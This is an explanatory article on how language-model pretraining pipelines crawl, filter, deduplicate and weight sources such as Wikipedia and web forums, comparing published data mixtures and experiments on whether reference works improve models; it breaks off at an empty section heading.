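# How pretraining pipelines trust sources that look authoritative

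## What a pretraining pipeline does and where sources enter it

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. During pretraining, it works through a huge body of text, called the corpus, and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions come closer to what the writers wrote. Developers measure the corpus in tokens. Reflection, an American company, pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the Russian company Yandex used 17.5 trillion for the model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

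Pretraining needs more text than anyone could commission, so developers collect it, mostly from the web, and then discard most of it. The pretraining pipeline is the chain of programs that does this. Encyclopedias, textbooks and scholarly papers are often added separately or given more weight than their share of the text, and automatic filters tend to keep web pages that resemble them.

Two pages about lead paint will show where this happens. One is an encyclopedia article, and the other is a forum thread in which a retired house painter explains how to tell whether old window frames are covered in lead paint.

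### From the web to clean text

A crawler, a program that fetches pages and follows their links, must first reach both pages. Most large corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes the results for free. Its October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages. The Mozilla Foundation found in 2024 that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of this archive.

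No crawl covers the whole web, so crawlers have to prioritize. Common Crawl does this partly by harmonic centrality, a score for how close a site lies to the rest of the web. For each other site, the calculation divides one by the number of links on the shortest path from there, then adds up the results. A well-known encyclopedia scores much higher than a hobby forum. But the crawler also obeys robots.txt, the file in which site owners state what crawlers may fetch, and limits its requests to each server. As a result, Common Crawl notes, highly ranked domains "tend to be underrepresented" in the archive. Yandex runs its own crawler and adds the pages that its search engine returns for users' queries, so search ranking also affects which pages it collects.

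The crawler brings back HTML, the code behind a page, which includes menus, buttons and advertisements. An extractor cuts this down to the text using rules of thumb. A common extractor, jusText, splits the page into blocks and judges each by its length, its links and its share of very common words. Long encyclopedic paragraphs pass easily, but the painter's two-line reply, between a user name and a date, looks a lot like clutter. Another extractor, trafilatura, aims to keep comments and lists as well, so the choice of extractor matters. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) put the same web pages through three extractors and then through identical filters. Of all the pages that survived the filters, 61% did so with only one of the three extractors. Encyclopedia pages can also lose content. jusText usually drops tables, so a table of national bans on lead paint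 would probably be lost.

The pipeline then applies filters that follow fixed rules. The best public account of them is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for every stage of that model. Its developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They removed addresses on a blocklist, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated text, known spam phrases, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Such rules are unlikely to remove an encyclopedia article, which is written in full sentences by people who follow a style guide, but are more likely to remove a thread with one-word replies and the same quoted passage under every answer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that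 once extraction has captured the comments on a page, about 7% of such pages pass the rules, the language check and a quality filter. Most pages of any kind fail, though, since the rules behind *Olmo 3* alone discarded 85% of all documents.

The forum thread does better than the encyclopedia article in deduplication, the removal of copies. Other sites copy encyclopedia articles freely, so the article might appear in the corpus dozens of times before this step and perhaps once afterwards. The painter's thread exists in one place and loses nothing. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues went from 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion by deleting exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across documents. They knew that a high number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but they deliberately gave up that signal and planned to repeat pages of their choosing later. Other developers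 make exceptions during deduplication itself. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a corpus in which most datasets were deduplicated, while small ones "confirmed" as high-quality were left unchanged.

The last filter for a web page is usually a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document by how closely it resembles examples the builders chose as good. If the examples are encyclopedic, pages that read like encyclopedia articles score higher. The examples for *Olmo 3* included explanations written on Reddit, so a painter's clear explanation may also score fairly well. Laboratories differ more in the examples they choose than in the order of the steps. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports the same sequence of extraction, rule-based filtering, deduplication and model-based filtering.

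All this assumes that both pages arrive through the crawl. In *Olmo 3*, the developers also added Wikipedia as a separate source. They stripped the formatting and dropped only entries of 25 words or fewer, without applying any symbol rules or quality score. They did not add any forum to the main pretraining stage in a comparable way.

### Mixing, training and midtraining

After cleaning the sources, the developers decide how much of each to use. A source's sampling weight is its share of all the tokens the model trains on. One full pass over a source is an epoch. If a source has N tokens and sampling weight w, and the training run uses T tokens in total, the model trains on that source for wT/N epochs.

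The mixture in *Olmo 3* departs far from natural proportions. A collection of mathematical web pages with 34.1 billion tokens supplied 152 billion tokens of training, or about four and a half epochs. The general web pool held 8.14 trillion tokens and supplied 4.51 trillion, just over half an epoch on average. So a source can make up most of the mixture, as the web does here with 76% of the tokens, while most of its pages are used less often than pages in a small, favoured collection. Some runs don't complete even one pass over their corpus. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a model that trained on 210 billion tokens from a corpus of 2.28 trillion, about 9% of one epoch.

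Ettinger and colleagues set their weights by experiment. They trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and tested them on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. They fitted formulas to the results to predict performance from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best prediction. That mixture gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software. Within each of 24 topics, they also sorted web pages into twenty tiers by quality score and repeated the higher tiers more often. In their example, they drop the lowest 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. If the encyclopedia article is in the top tier and the painter's thread is just above the cutoff, the article appears in the training data seven times and the thread about once.

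Developers can also change the weights of sources during training. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) puts books, encyclopedias, academic papers and scientific material at roughly 10% of the mixture and describes raising their concentration near the end. Pages can also gain extra weight by accident. The *OPEN-1B* (2026) developers combined existing public datasets and relied on earlier teams' quality filters. Two of those datasets draw on the same web, and nobody removed the overlap, so a page that passed both filters can count twice.

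During training, the model ordinarily receives bare text, with no quality score and no label showing whether a sentence came from an encyclopedia or a forum. A source's weight affects the model only through how often its text appears, but that frequency matters. Yandex found that factual web pages that had helped in short training runs did not bring the expected gains in long ones. Its developers attributed this to each useful fact having become a smaller share of a much larger mixture. Running more epochs over the same pages did not fix the problem, but showing the model the same facts in new wordings gave better results.

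Many developers now end pretraining with midtraining, a stage that uses a smaller and more selective mixture. For *Olmo 3*, this stage covered 100 billion tokens and included Wikipedia and Reddit text that language models had rewritten. Reading-comprehension questions based on Wikipedia passages made up 3% of the mixture. Multiple-choice questions based on Reddit threads made up 5.9%, a larger share than Wikipedia's, but they no longer looked like forum text. The threads came from academically relevant communities, so one about window frames may not have qualified.

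After pretraining, a model can be trained further on new text with the same next-token objective, which is called continued pretraining. Yandex built its previous model this way, starting from one by the Chinese company Alibaba. Finetuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach a particular behaviour such as answering questions.

### Admission, weight and belief

When people say that a model or its makers "trust" a source, they may mean that its text gets into the corpus (admission), that the text appears there more often than other text (weight), or that the trained model treats its claims as true (belief). Arguments about training data often conflate these, though a source can easily receive one kind of trust but not another.

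Suppose the encyclopedia article gives the wrong year for a ban on lead paint and the painter gives the right one. The crawler ranks pages by links, the extractor uses layout, the rules check length and symbols, deduplication looks for matching strings, and the classifier measures resemblance to reference text. None of these steps checks whether the year is correct. The pipeline can therefore keep the article and give it seven times the weight, while removing the painter's thread because it has too many short lines.

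Benchmark questions have right answers, so benchmark scores reflect the accuracy of sources to some extent. A source full of false statements about the subjects a benchmark covers should lower the score, and a developer would then reduce that source's weight. But the experiments compare whole sources or topics, often billions of tokens at a time. The result won't change because of a wrong date on one page, or even a thousand wrong dates on a subject that no benchmark covers.

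The pipeline also loses pages that demonstrably help. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex's researchers used web search to find pages useful for answering factual questions, and confirmed in test runs that training on those pages raised factual scores. Only 35% of the pages were in their own final corpus. The filters had discarded 24%, and the other 41% had never been collected, so most of the loss happened before filtering. This is a direct measurement, but it covers only one company's pipeline and one set of questions.

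Graf and colleagues point out that finding a text in a corpus does not show how it affected the model, and they trained separate models to find out. In the lead paint case, the training data may contain both years, worded differently and appearing a different number of times, and how the filters rated the two pages does not determine which year the model will repeat.

### Why builders rely on stand-ins for truth

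People don't check every document in a pretraining corpus, mostly because there are too many. *Olmo 3* had 9.7 billion web documents after deduplication. At one minute per document, a person working 2,000 hours a year would read 120,000 a year and need about 80,000 years to read them all. Checking a page's claims, such as those about lead paint, would probably take longer than a minute.

Builders can't avoid the problem by training only on sources they already trust, because those sources contain too little text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) note in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that the carefully curated sets used as examples of quality are typically too small to train on. The Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in the *Olmo 3* pool comes to 3.7 billion tokens. A training run of 5.9 trillion tokens that used only this text would have to repeat it about 1,600 times.

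Assessing pages carefully takes a great deal of computation at this scale. Yandex had a classifier with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that picked out factual pages better than its smaller ones, but calculated that running it on the whole corpus would take more than 200,000 hours of processor time on specialised chips. The company used less demanding filters first and ran the large classifier on only about 5% of the pages. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, call using the strongest models on trillions of tokens "prohibitively expensive". Among the well-known pipelines they compared, they judged that C4 and DCLM do not address factual accuracy and that FineWeb and Nemotron-CC capture it only in part.

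Some newer filters include accuracy as a criterion. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a model that scores educational web text for factual accuracy, among other things, and a corpus that keeps only documents in the upper half on each of three scores. The model scores each page in 512-token pieces, without access to any other source. It may well detect a claim that contradicts what it learned in training. But if a confident paragraph gives a plausible wrong year, the model has only that paragraph as evidence, and its own training text came through a similar pipeline.

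A filter that agrees with human judgements of quality does not necessarily select the best training data. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways of building corpora, had sixteen graduate students and professors in AI judge the quality of 499 random web documents, then measured how well various filters agreed with them. The filter that agreed best ranked a document people liked above one they disliked about 82% of the time. The model trained on its selection scored around 28.5% on the project's benchmarks, while several filters that agreed less with the judges produced models that scored above 31%. The sample was small, and the judges were rating usefulness for training, not checking facts. Still, the result gives a builder who wants a higher score little reason to prefer the filter that best matches human judgement.

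## How often reference works are repeated in training

In words, the formula for the number of epochs a model spends on a source is:

epochs = sampling weight × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

In the pretraining mixtures published in the early 2020s, developers repeated reference works more often than ordinary web text. In recent open models, Wikipedia has a much smaller weight in the main stage of pretraining, and the most heavily repeated text is often web pages that a quality classifier scores highly.

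### A worked example

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists the training mixture for OpenAI's GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens. English Wikipedia contained 3 billion tokens and had a weight of 3% in the mixture, so GPT-3 trained on it for 0.03 × 300 ÷ 3 = 3 epochs. The filtered Common Crawl text contained 410 billion tokens and had a weight of 60%, which gives 0.60 × 300 ÷ 410 = 0.44 epochs.

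The paper's table also has 0.44 for Common Crawl, but it has 3.4 for Wikipedia. Rounding can explain the Wikipedia gap, since a weight printed as 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, and the five printed weights add up to 101%. But it doesn't explain the gap for WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to, where the formula gives about 3.5 epochs and the table has 2.9. Published epoch counts are best read as approximate.

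If the encyclopedia article on lead paint was in this corpus, the model saw it three or four times. The retired painter's forum thread, if it survived the filters, had slightly less than a 50% chance of appearing at all. Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of those used in training. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they sampled datasets they viewed as higher-quality more often, accepting "a small amount of overfitting in exchange for higher quality training data". Overfitting means learning particular texts so closely that the model does worse on new ones.

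### Fixed weights for named sources

Other developers soon copied the practice. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) assembled *The Pile*, an open corpus of 22 sources, and cited GPT-3 as the precedent for giving the better ones more weight. One full pass over the corpus includes three passes over English Wikipedia and one over text from Common Crawl. Wikipedia's weight was still only 1.53%, measured in bytes instead of tokens, because it is small next to the corpus's papers, books and code. They also repeated sources that aren't reference works. Hacker News comments, chat logs from Ubuntu users and emails from the bankrupt company Enron each got two passes, as did biomedical papers.

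Google gave Wikipedia a weight of 6% in *GLaM* (2021), twice its weight in GPT-3. The Wikipedia data contained 3 billion tokens, so it was repeated twice for every 100 billion tokens of training. Google's researchers based the weights partly on how well each source performed in a smaller model. They also wanted to keep small sources "such as Wikipedia from being over-sampled", so they considered 6% a restrained weight.

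*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta, 2023) reports drawing 4.5% of training tokens from Wikipedia and 67% from Common Crawl. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, this came to 2.45 epochs of Wikipedia and 1.10 of Common Crawl. These figures imply that the Wikipedia text contained about 26 billion tokens, far more than GPT-3's 3 billion, because it covered 20 languages. The smaller LLaMA models used the same proportions but trained on 1 trillion tokens, which works out at only 1.75 epochs of Wikipedia.

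Wikipedia's advantage over ordinary web text had also shrunk. GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia nearly eight times as often as Common Crawl, and the LLaMA models' training a little over twice as often. Most of that change came from heavier use of web text, since the larger run used all of its Common Crawl text at least once.

A high number of epochs doesn't always mean that developers regarded a source as authoritative. Bellagente, Tow and colleagues (2024), in *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report*, gave Wikipedia three epochs and fan fiction four. Repeating a small collection takes little compute. The fan fiction was a selection of 50,000 documents, so even with four epochs it made up 0.18% of the run, against 3.63% for Wikipedia.

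### Longer runs and a fixed encyclopedia

Training runs have grown much faster than Wikipedia. *Olmo 3* had 3.7 billion tokens of encyclopedic text, from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, which was only a little more than GPT-3 had, but its main pretraining mixture was about twenty times as long. Giving this text the same 3% weight as in GPT-3 would have required 48 epochs. *Olmo 3* avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times, because the benefit of further repeats falls off quickly. At seven epochs, the encyclopedic text would have had a weight of 0.44%.

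The actual weight was 0.04%, or about 0.7 epochs. The developers could have given these sources ten times as much weight within their own limit, so the shortage of text explains only part of the decline. Their stated policy was to save small but valuable sources for midtraining, because such sources may have little effect at the scale of pretraining.

| Mixture | Source | Weight of Wikipedia | Epochs of Wikipedia | Epochs of the largest web source |
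|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | 3% | 3.4 | 0.44 |
| The Pile | Gao and colleagues | 1.53% (of bytes) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA | Touvron and colleagues | 4.5% | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Stable LM 2 | Bellagente and colleagues | 3.63% | 3.0 | 1.15 |
| Olmo 3, main stage | Ettinger and colleagues | 0.04% | 0.7 | 0.55 |

These figures count only the copy of Wikipedia that developers add separately. The web crawl can also contain encyclopedia articles or copies of them.

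### Repetition by quality score

Under the older mixtures, every page in a source had the same weight. *Olmo 3* treats web pages differently depending on their scores, using a method its developers call quality-aware upsampling. It works as follows:

1. The developers rank the web pages in each topic by quality score and divide the ranking into twenty equal tiers.
2. The experiments with small models determine how many tokens to take from the topic. Dividing this number by the tokens the topic contains gives the average number of times its text has to appear.
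3. The developers discard the bottom 40% of the ranking and set a maximum of seven repeats for any tier, a limit they found by experiment.
4. They fit a curve that rises with quality. If x is a page's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1, and a is the cutoff of 0.4, the height of the curve above the cutoff is C(x − a)^p · e^(λ(x − a)). A program searches for values of C, p and λ that make the area under the curve equal to the required average, without pushing the top tier above seven.
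5. The average height of the curve across a tier is the number of times that tier appears in training.

Even if the top 5% of pages appears seven times, as in the developers' example, how often lower-ranked pages appear depends on how much text the mixture takes from the topic. Suppose a topic contains 100 billion tokens and the mixture takes 195 billion, counting repeats. A curve with C = 1, p = 0 and λ of about 3.4 meets these conditions, and it uses pages just above the cutoff about once. If the mixture takes only 100 billion tokens, the same kind of curve has to be much steeper to still use the top tier seven times. Pages in the tier just above the cutoff then appear about 0.06 times on average, so only around one in sixteen is included.

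The painter's thread would probably be filed under "Home and Hobbies". The mixture favoured science, mathematics and software, so a window-frame thread with a middling score probably had a poor chance, even if the score was above the cutoff.

Ettinger and colleagues compared quality-aware upsampling, which repeats higher-scoring pages more often, with flat filtering, which keeps only the best-scoring pages and repeats them all equally. They used models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, and measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct answers. Quality-aware upsampling scored 1.000 on question answering, against 1.031 for the best flat filter, and its lead was larger in mathematics and code. This is good evidence for repeating pages unevenly once a developer has chosen a quality score, but the comparison did not test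 whether encyclopedias deserve extra weight.

As a result, a web page in the top tier can appear up to seven times, about ten times as often as an article in the separate copy of Wikipedia. The most repeated pages in this mixture are now the ones the classifier rates highest, rather than encyclopedia articles.

Other developers use fewer tiers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained in Munich largely on web text that the chip company NVIDIA had already sorted by quality. The Soofi developers used the original pages in the high tier three times and most of those in the medium-high tier once. They left out the medium tier, which held more than 4 trillion tokens. Good German text was scarcer, so they kept the top tenth of a German web collection, ranked by an educational-quality score, and used it 8.4 times.

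### Reference works in midtraining

Reference works can make up a larger share of midtraining than of pretraining, because midtraining uses far fewer tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI's predecessor to Olmo 3. Wikipedia and Wikibooks contributed 3.7 billion tokens to its main pretraining corpus, about 0.09% of the total. For midtraining, the developers prepared samples of three sizes. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, reprints their composition. One pass over Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 7.11% of the 50-billion-token sample and 3.57% of the 100-billion-token sample. Four passes made up 4.86% of the 300-billion-token sample.

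For *Olmo 3*, the developers dropped the articles themselves from midtraining and used only the reading-comprehension questions based on them.

Partway through pretraining, NVIDIA switches from a data mixture chosen for variety to one chosen for quality. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) both give Wikipedia as the example of a high-quality source for the second phase. NVIDIA has also made that phase longer, starting it after 94% of training for Nano, 80% for Super and about 75% for the largest model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Ultra's second phase uses roughly 5 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the whole *Olmo 3* pretraining run. Web text fell from about 49% of the mixture to 38% in that phase. NVIDIA also had a language model write factual questions from Wikipedia articles, and in a trial run these raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of facts from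 40% to 50%.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens in five stages. Its developers added Wikipedia as a separate source only in the last stage, which covered 1.5 trillion tokens. The sources they list for that stage contain nearly 3 trillion tokens, of which Wikipedia accounts for 33 billion, or about 1.1%. Training used only about half of the listed tokens, so if the stage drew on every source in proportion to its size, it covered about half of the Wikipedia text. By then the developers had also tightened their selection of web pages, from the best-scoring third to the best-scoring tenth in most of the major languages other than English.

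Textbooks got similar treatment in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text and a model, Comma, trained on it. In the final 37.7 billion tokens of training, the developers used three collections of open textbooks twice and only 30% of their Common Crawl text. But the textbooks supplied only 2.1 billion of those tokens, while Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, supplied 5.6 billion even though the developers used only a quarter of it.

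Some of the encyclopedic material that developers repeat is machine-written. In the first phase of training Soofi S, its developers made five passes through a synthetic collection that includes Wikipedia-style rewrites, mathematics and competition problems. The collection made up 5.9% of that phase. Academic text and Wikipedia together made up about 6.4% of the second phase, but the combined figure doesn't show Wikipedia's share.

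### What developers do not publish

Even fairly open reports often combine encyclopedias with other sources in a single category, as the *Index SLM* report does. Others give less detail. Meta published LLaMA's full table in February 2023, but five months later the model card in *Llama 2* (2023) described the pretraining data as 2 trillion tokens from publicly available sources. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's researchers changed the mixture during training and reduced the share of subsets they later judged to be of lower quality, but its account of those changes does not name the subsets.

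Bellagente and colleagues complained in 2024 that reports on leading models often omit the data sources and sampling weights. The Soofi developers made much the same complaint two years later, writing that it was common to disclose only a total token count. That total is not enough to calculate how often Wikipedia was repeated in training, which also depends on the source's sampling weight and size.

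OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish mixture tables for their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether Wikipedia makes up 0.04% or 4% of the training text, how many times the models train on it, or whether the companies save it for midtraining. Nor can they tell which web pages the companies repeat, or what score a page needs to be repeated. OpenAI did publish the mixture weights for GPT-3 in 2020, and that table is still the public record of how it treats Wikipedia.

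## Whether giving reference works more weight improves a model

OpenAI's researchers repeated Wikipedia in GPT-3's training because they judged it to be better text. Other groups have since tested this kind of judgement by training models on different mixtures and comparing their scores. Extra curated text tends to help when the rest of the corpus is loosely filtered web text, but it slightly lowered scores in the one test that used strictly filtered web text. When an algorithm chooses the weights, Wikipedia usually gets between 1% and 10% of the weight, and general web text gets most of the rest.

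### Weights chosen with small models

Trying out many mixtures on a large model would cost far too much, so researchers choose weights with small ones. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, did this for The Pile and its 22 sources. Their method relies on loss, a number that is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text it has to predict. It works as follows:

1. Train a small reference model, in this case with 280 million parameters, on the default weights.
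2. Train a second model of the same size, called the proxy. At each step, calculate its excess loss on each source, which is its loss minus the reference model's loss, averaged over tokens and with negative values set to zero. Multiply each source's weight by e^(excess loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. A little smoothing keeps every weight above zero.
3. Average the weights over the whole run and train the large model on the result.

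A source gains weight while the proxy model still predicts its text less well than the reference model does. It gets little weight if the proxy catches up quickly, or if the text is so unpredictable that neither model can learn much from it.

The large model had 8 billion parameters and trained on about 105 billion tokens. Its average accuracy on five tasks was 26.6% with the new weights, up from 20.0% with The Pile's default weights. With the new weights, it also reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

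Wikipedia's weight fell from 9.19% to 6.99%, while Common Crawl text rose from 11% to 61%. The weights of scholarly sources mostly fell, with scientific preprints dropping from 10.5% to 0.4% and full-text biomedical papers from 10.7% to 0.5%, although philosophy papers rose from 0.3% to 2.7%. Wikipedia's default of 9.19% is higher than the 1.53% in The Pile's own table because Xie and colleagues counted examples of up to 1,024 tokens instead of bytes, which probably inflates sources with many short entries.

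Despite the lower weight, the model got better at predicting Wikipedia articles it had not trained on. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 24.6% to 34.9%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that the text in between teaches it things that carry over to other sources. If so, a model can learn more of an encyclopedia's content when the encyclopedia makes up less of its training data.

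This doesn't make 7% the right weight for Wikipedia, because the weight changed with the size of the proxy model. When Xie and colleagues used a proxy with 1 billion parameters, the same method gave Wikipedia 9.62%, slightly more than the default, and favoured a different web source. That mixture beat the default by 2.3 points. The 6.5-point gain was the largest from four proxy sizes, and the other three gave gains of between 1.1 and 2.5 points. Still, the method does seem to give reasonable weights. On the data for Google's GLaM model, it started from equal weights and settled on 5% for Wikipedia, close to the 6% that Google had chosen partly from benchmark results. But Bellagente and colleagues found that the method gave poor weights when sources differ greatly in size and density, as the web and curated collections do.

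In *REGMIX*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used 512 tiny models instead of one proxy. Each model had 1 million parameters and was trained on 1 billion tokens from a different random mixture of 17 sources in The Pile. Then, much as the *Olmo 3* developers did later, they fitted a regression formula to predict the loss on Common Crawl text from the mixture weights. Such a formula can score a million untested mixtures in seconds. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of the resulting mixture.

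To check the formula, they also trained 64 models of that larger size on random mixtures. The predicted ranking of these models closely matched the actual one, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

Among the 64 models, loss on Common Crawl text tracked scores on most benchmarks more closely than loss on Wikipedia did. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short passage, the correlation with Common Crawl loss was close to 1. Liu and colleagues had expected Wikipedia loss to be the best guide, since many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia. The finding links benchmark scores to how well a model predicts a source, not to how much of that source it trained on.

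The published mixtures also allow the second comparison. Among the first 16 of the 64 models, the average score has a correlation of about 0.89 with the share of Common Crawl text and about −0.09 with the share of Wikipedia. Two of these models had about 17% Wikipedia. The one with 34% Common Crawl text scored 47.3, and the one with 19% scored 45.8. Sixteen models is a small sample, but within it Wikipedia's share did not predict the score.

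| Mixture (1 billion parameters) | Common Crawl text | Wikipedia | Average of 14 benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human" weights for The Pile | 14.2% | 11.7% | 45.1 | 28.6 |
| DoReMi | 74.3% | 8.6% | 46.8 | 28.9 |
| Common Crawl text only | 100% | 0% | 46.8 | 28.5 |
| RegMix | 87% | 1.6% | 47.3 | 28.7 |

A model trained without a separate copy of Wikipedia beat one that gave Wikipedia a weight of 11.7%, and the RegMix mixture, which gave it 1.6%, did best. RegMix also beat the "human" weights in tests with models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens.

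There are two problems with reading this as evidence against Wikipedia. The first is that the losing baseline probably had several times more Wikipedia than The Pile's builders intended, and less web text. Liu and colleagues took its "human" weights from Xie and colleagues, who had counted examples, and appear to have applied them to tokens. By bytes, Wikipedia makes up only about 2% of these 17 sources, even with the three passes the builders gave it.

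The other problem is that MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, was too hard to show any difference in knowledge between these small models. Guessing scores 25%, and all four mixtures scored between 28.5 and 28.9 in a separate evaluation that averaged five runs. More web text did make the models better at everyday language and common sense. In the same evaluation, the HellaSwag score rose from 36.5 with the "human" weights to 42.1 with RegMix.

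### Adding curated sources to web text

The DataComp-LM researchers tested whether adding the usual curated sources helps when a developer already has a corpus of filtered web pages. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens, using either web text alone or a mix of 67% web text and 33% Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. The mix roughly matched the proportions that Meta had used for LLaMA, and the curated text came from RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data. They ran the comparison with four versions of the web text.

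| Web text | Web text alone | With curated sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's Common Crawl text | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

DCLM-Baseline is the project's own corpus, which keeps only the 10% of pages that its quality classifier scores highest. The curated sources are the same in every row, but they replace different text. It is easy to find better text than the third of C4 they replace. Replacing a third of DCLM-Baseline made the model worse overall because that text is much harder to improve on.

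The comparison may have been unfair, since the web pages had gone through a strict filter and the curated sources had not. So the researchers put the curated sources through the same classifier, kept only the highest-scoring documents, and added one source at a time to the web text. None of the sources improved on the 31.7 that web text scored alone. Adding filtered papers gave 31.5, filtered Wikipedia 31.0, filtered books 30.6 and filtered code 30.0.

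The drop for Wikipedia is small, though. Web text alone scored 31.1 in the first test and 31.7 in the second, so two runs on much the same data differed by almost as much as that drop. The researchers noted that they could not study variation between runs enough. The tests are decent evidence that Wikipedia adds little to good web text at this scale, but weak evidence that it makes a model worse.

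Too much repetition can't explain the result. At LLaMA's weight of 4.5%, the models would have trained on about 1.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, about a twentieth of the roughly 24 billion that Bellagente and colleagues counted in the RedPajama copy. Language may be part of the explanation. LLaMA's Wikipedia text covered 20 languages, and if this copy did too, many of its articles would have done little for English benchmarks.

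The project's largest model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. Its developers added code and mathematical text because models trained only on their web corpus were weak in those areas, but they did not add a separate copy of Wikipedia. The model scored 63.7% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, while Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, scored 66.2%. A model can therefore do fairly well on such a test without extra weight for an encyclopedia, although the web crawl may have contained many encyclopedia pages.

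Bellagente and colleagues got a more favourable result for curated text when they chose the mixture for Stable LM 2. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The control mixture had 69% English web text, 7% code and 23% curated sources. Another mixture had more academic text and books, which raised the curated share to 46%, and only 49% web text. The average score rose from 38.76 to 39.41.

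The two results can both be right, for several reasons:

- **The web text was different.** Stability AI's came from CulturaX, a cleaned web collection. The developers had dropped one part of it because the pages were full of leftover code, and they describe no strict quality filter for the rest. It was probably closer to C4 than to DCLM-Baseline, and DataComp-LM also found that curated sources help C4.
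- **The tasks were different.** The largest gain, from 30.9 to 32.7, was on LAMBADA, where a model has to guess the last word of a passage from a novel. The developers had just added a lot of novels. On English common-sense questions, the score fell from 66.5 to 65.9.
- **The starting point was different.** Stability AI compared a mixture that had some curated text with one that had more. DataComp-LM compared none with some.

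The Stability AI test also provides little evidence about encyclopedias, because the developers increased the weight of academic text and books and left the weight of the other curated sources unchanged. Much of the book text was fiction.

Both results are hard to apply to a full training run, because a weight that causes almost no repetition in a short test can cause a lot in the full run. In runs of 28 or 100 billion tokens, a model sees only part of a large curated source. In the final Stable LM 2 run of 2 trillion tokens, the model went through the same Wikipedia collection three times and one collection of books six times.

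### Subject instead of origin

An encyclopedia differs from the average web page in subject as well as authority, with more science and less celebrity gossip. If giving Wikipedia extra weight improves a model, some of the improvement may come from the subjects it covers.

Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, tried mixing training data by topic. They used SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens from seven sources, including Wikipedia, books and Common Crawl. They grouped its documents by meaning into 10,000 clusters and then into 300, named the clusters with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and merged the names into 12 topics such as science, health, law and entertainment. Then they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks.

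Random sampling scored 43.49. When the researchers used RegMix to set the weights, mixing by source scored 43.89 and mixing by topic scored 44.39. A simpler formula that gives small groups more than their natural share scored 43.81 by source and 44.67 by topic. The best score was 45.23, which is 1.74 above random sampling. It came from a rule the researchers made up by hand, which added ten percentage points each to science, relationships and health and then rescaled the weights.

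The gains seem to come from training on the topics that the tests cover. Extra science text raised the average on three knowledge tests from 54.5 to 58.1 but did not change the score for common-sense reasoning. Peng and colleagues sorted the test questions into the same 12 topics and found that science was the largest topic in all three knowledge tests. When they trained a model further on extra text about relationships, it did best on common-sense reasoning. The relationships topic includes advice about love and communication, which is very different from encyclopedia text.

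Under this scheme, an encyclopedia article on lead poisoning and a nurse's blog post about it would probably get the same weight. Mixing by source could weight them differently, but it would give the encyclopedia's articles on lead poisoning and soap operas the same weight. The experiment suggests that subject is at least as useful as origin for setting weights. It doesn't show how much origin matters within a subject, because nobody compared encyclopedia articles with other pages on the same topics. The topic labels are also rough. GPT-4o's first choice of topic for a document matched the assigned one only 57% of the time.

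### How often scarce text can be repeated

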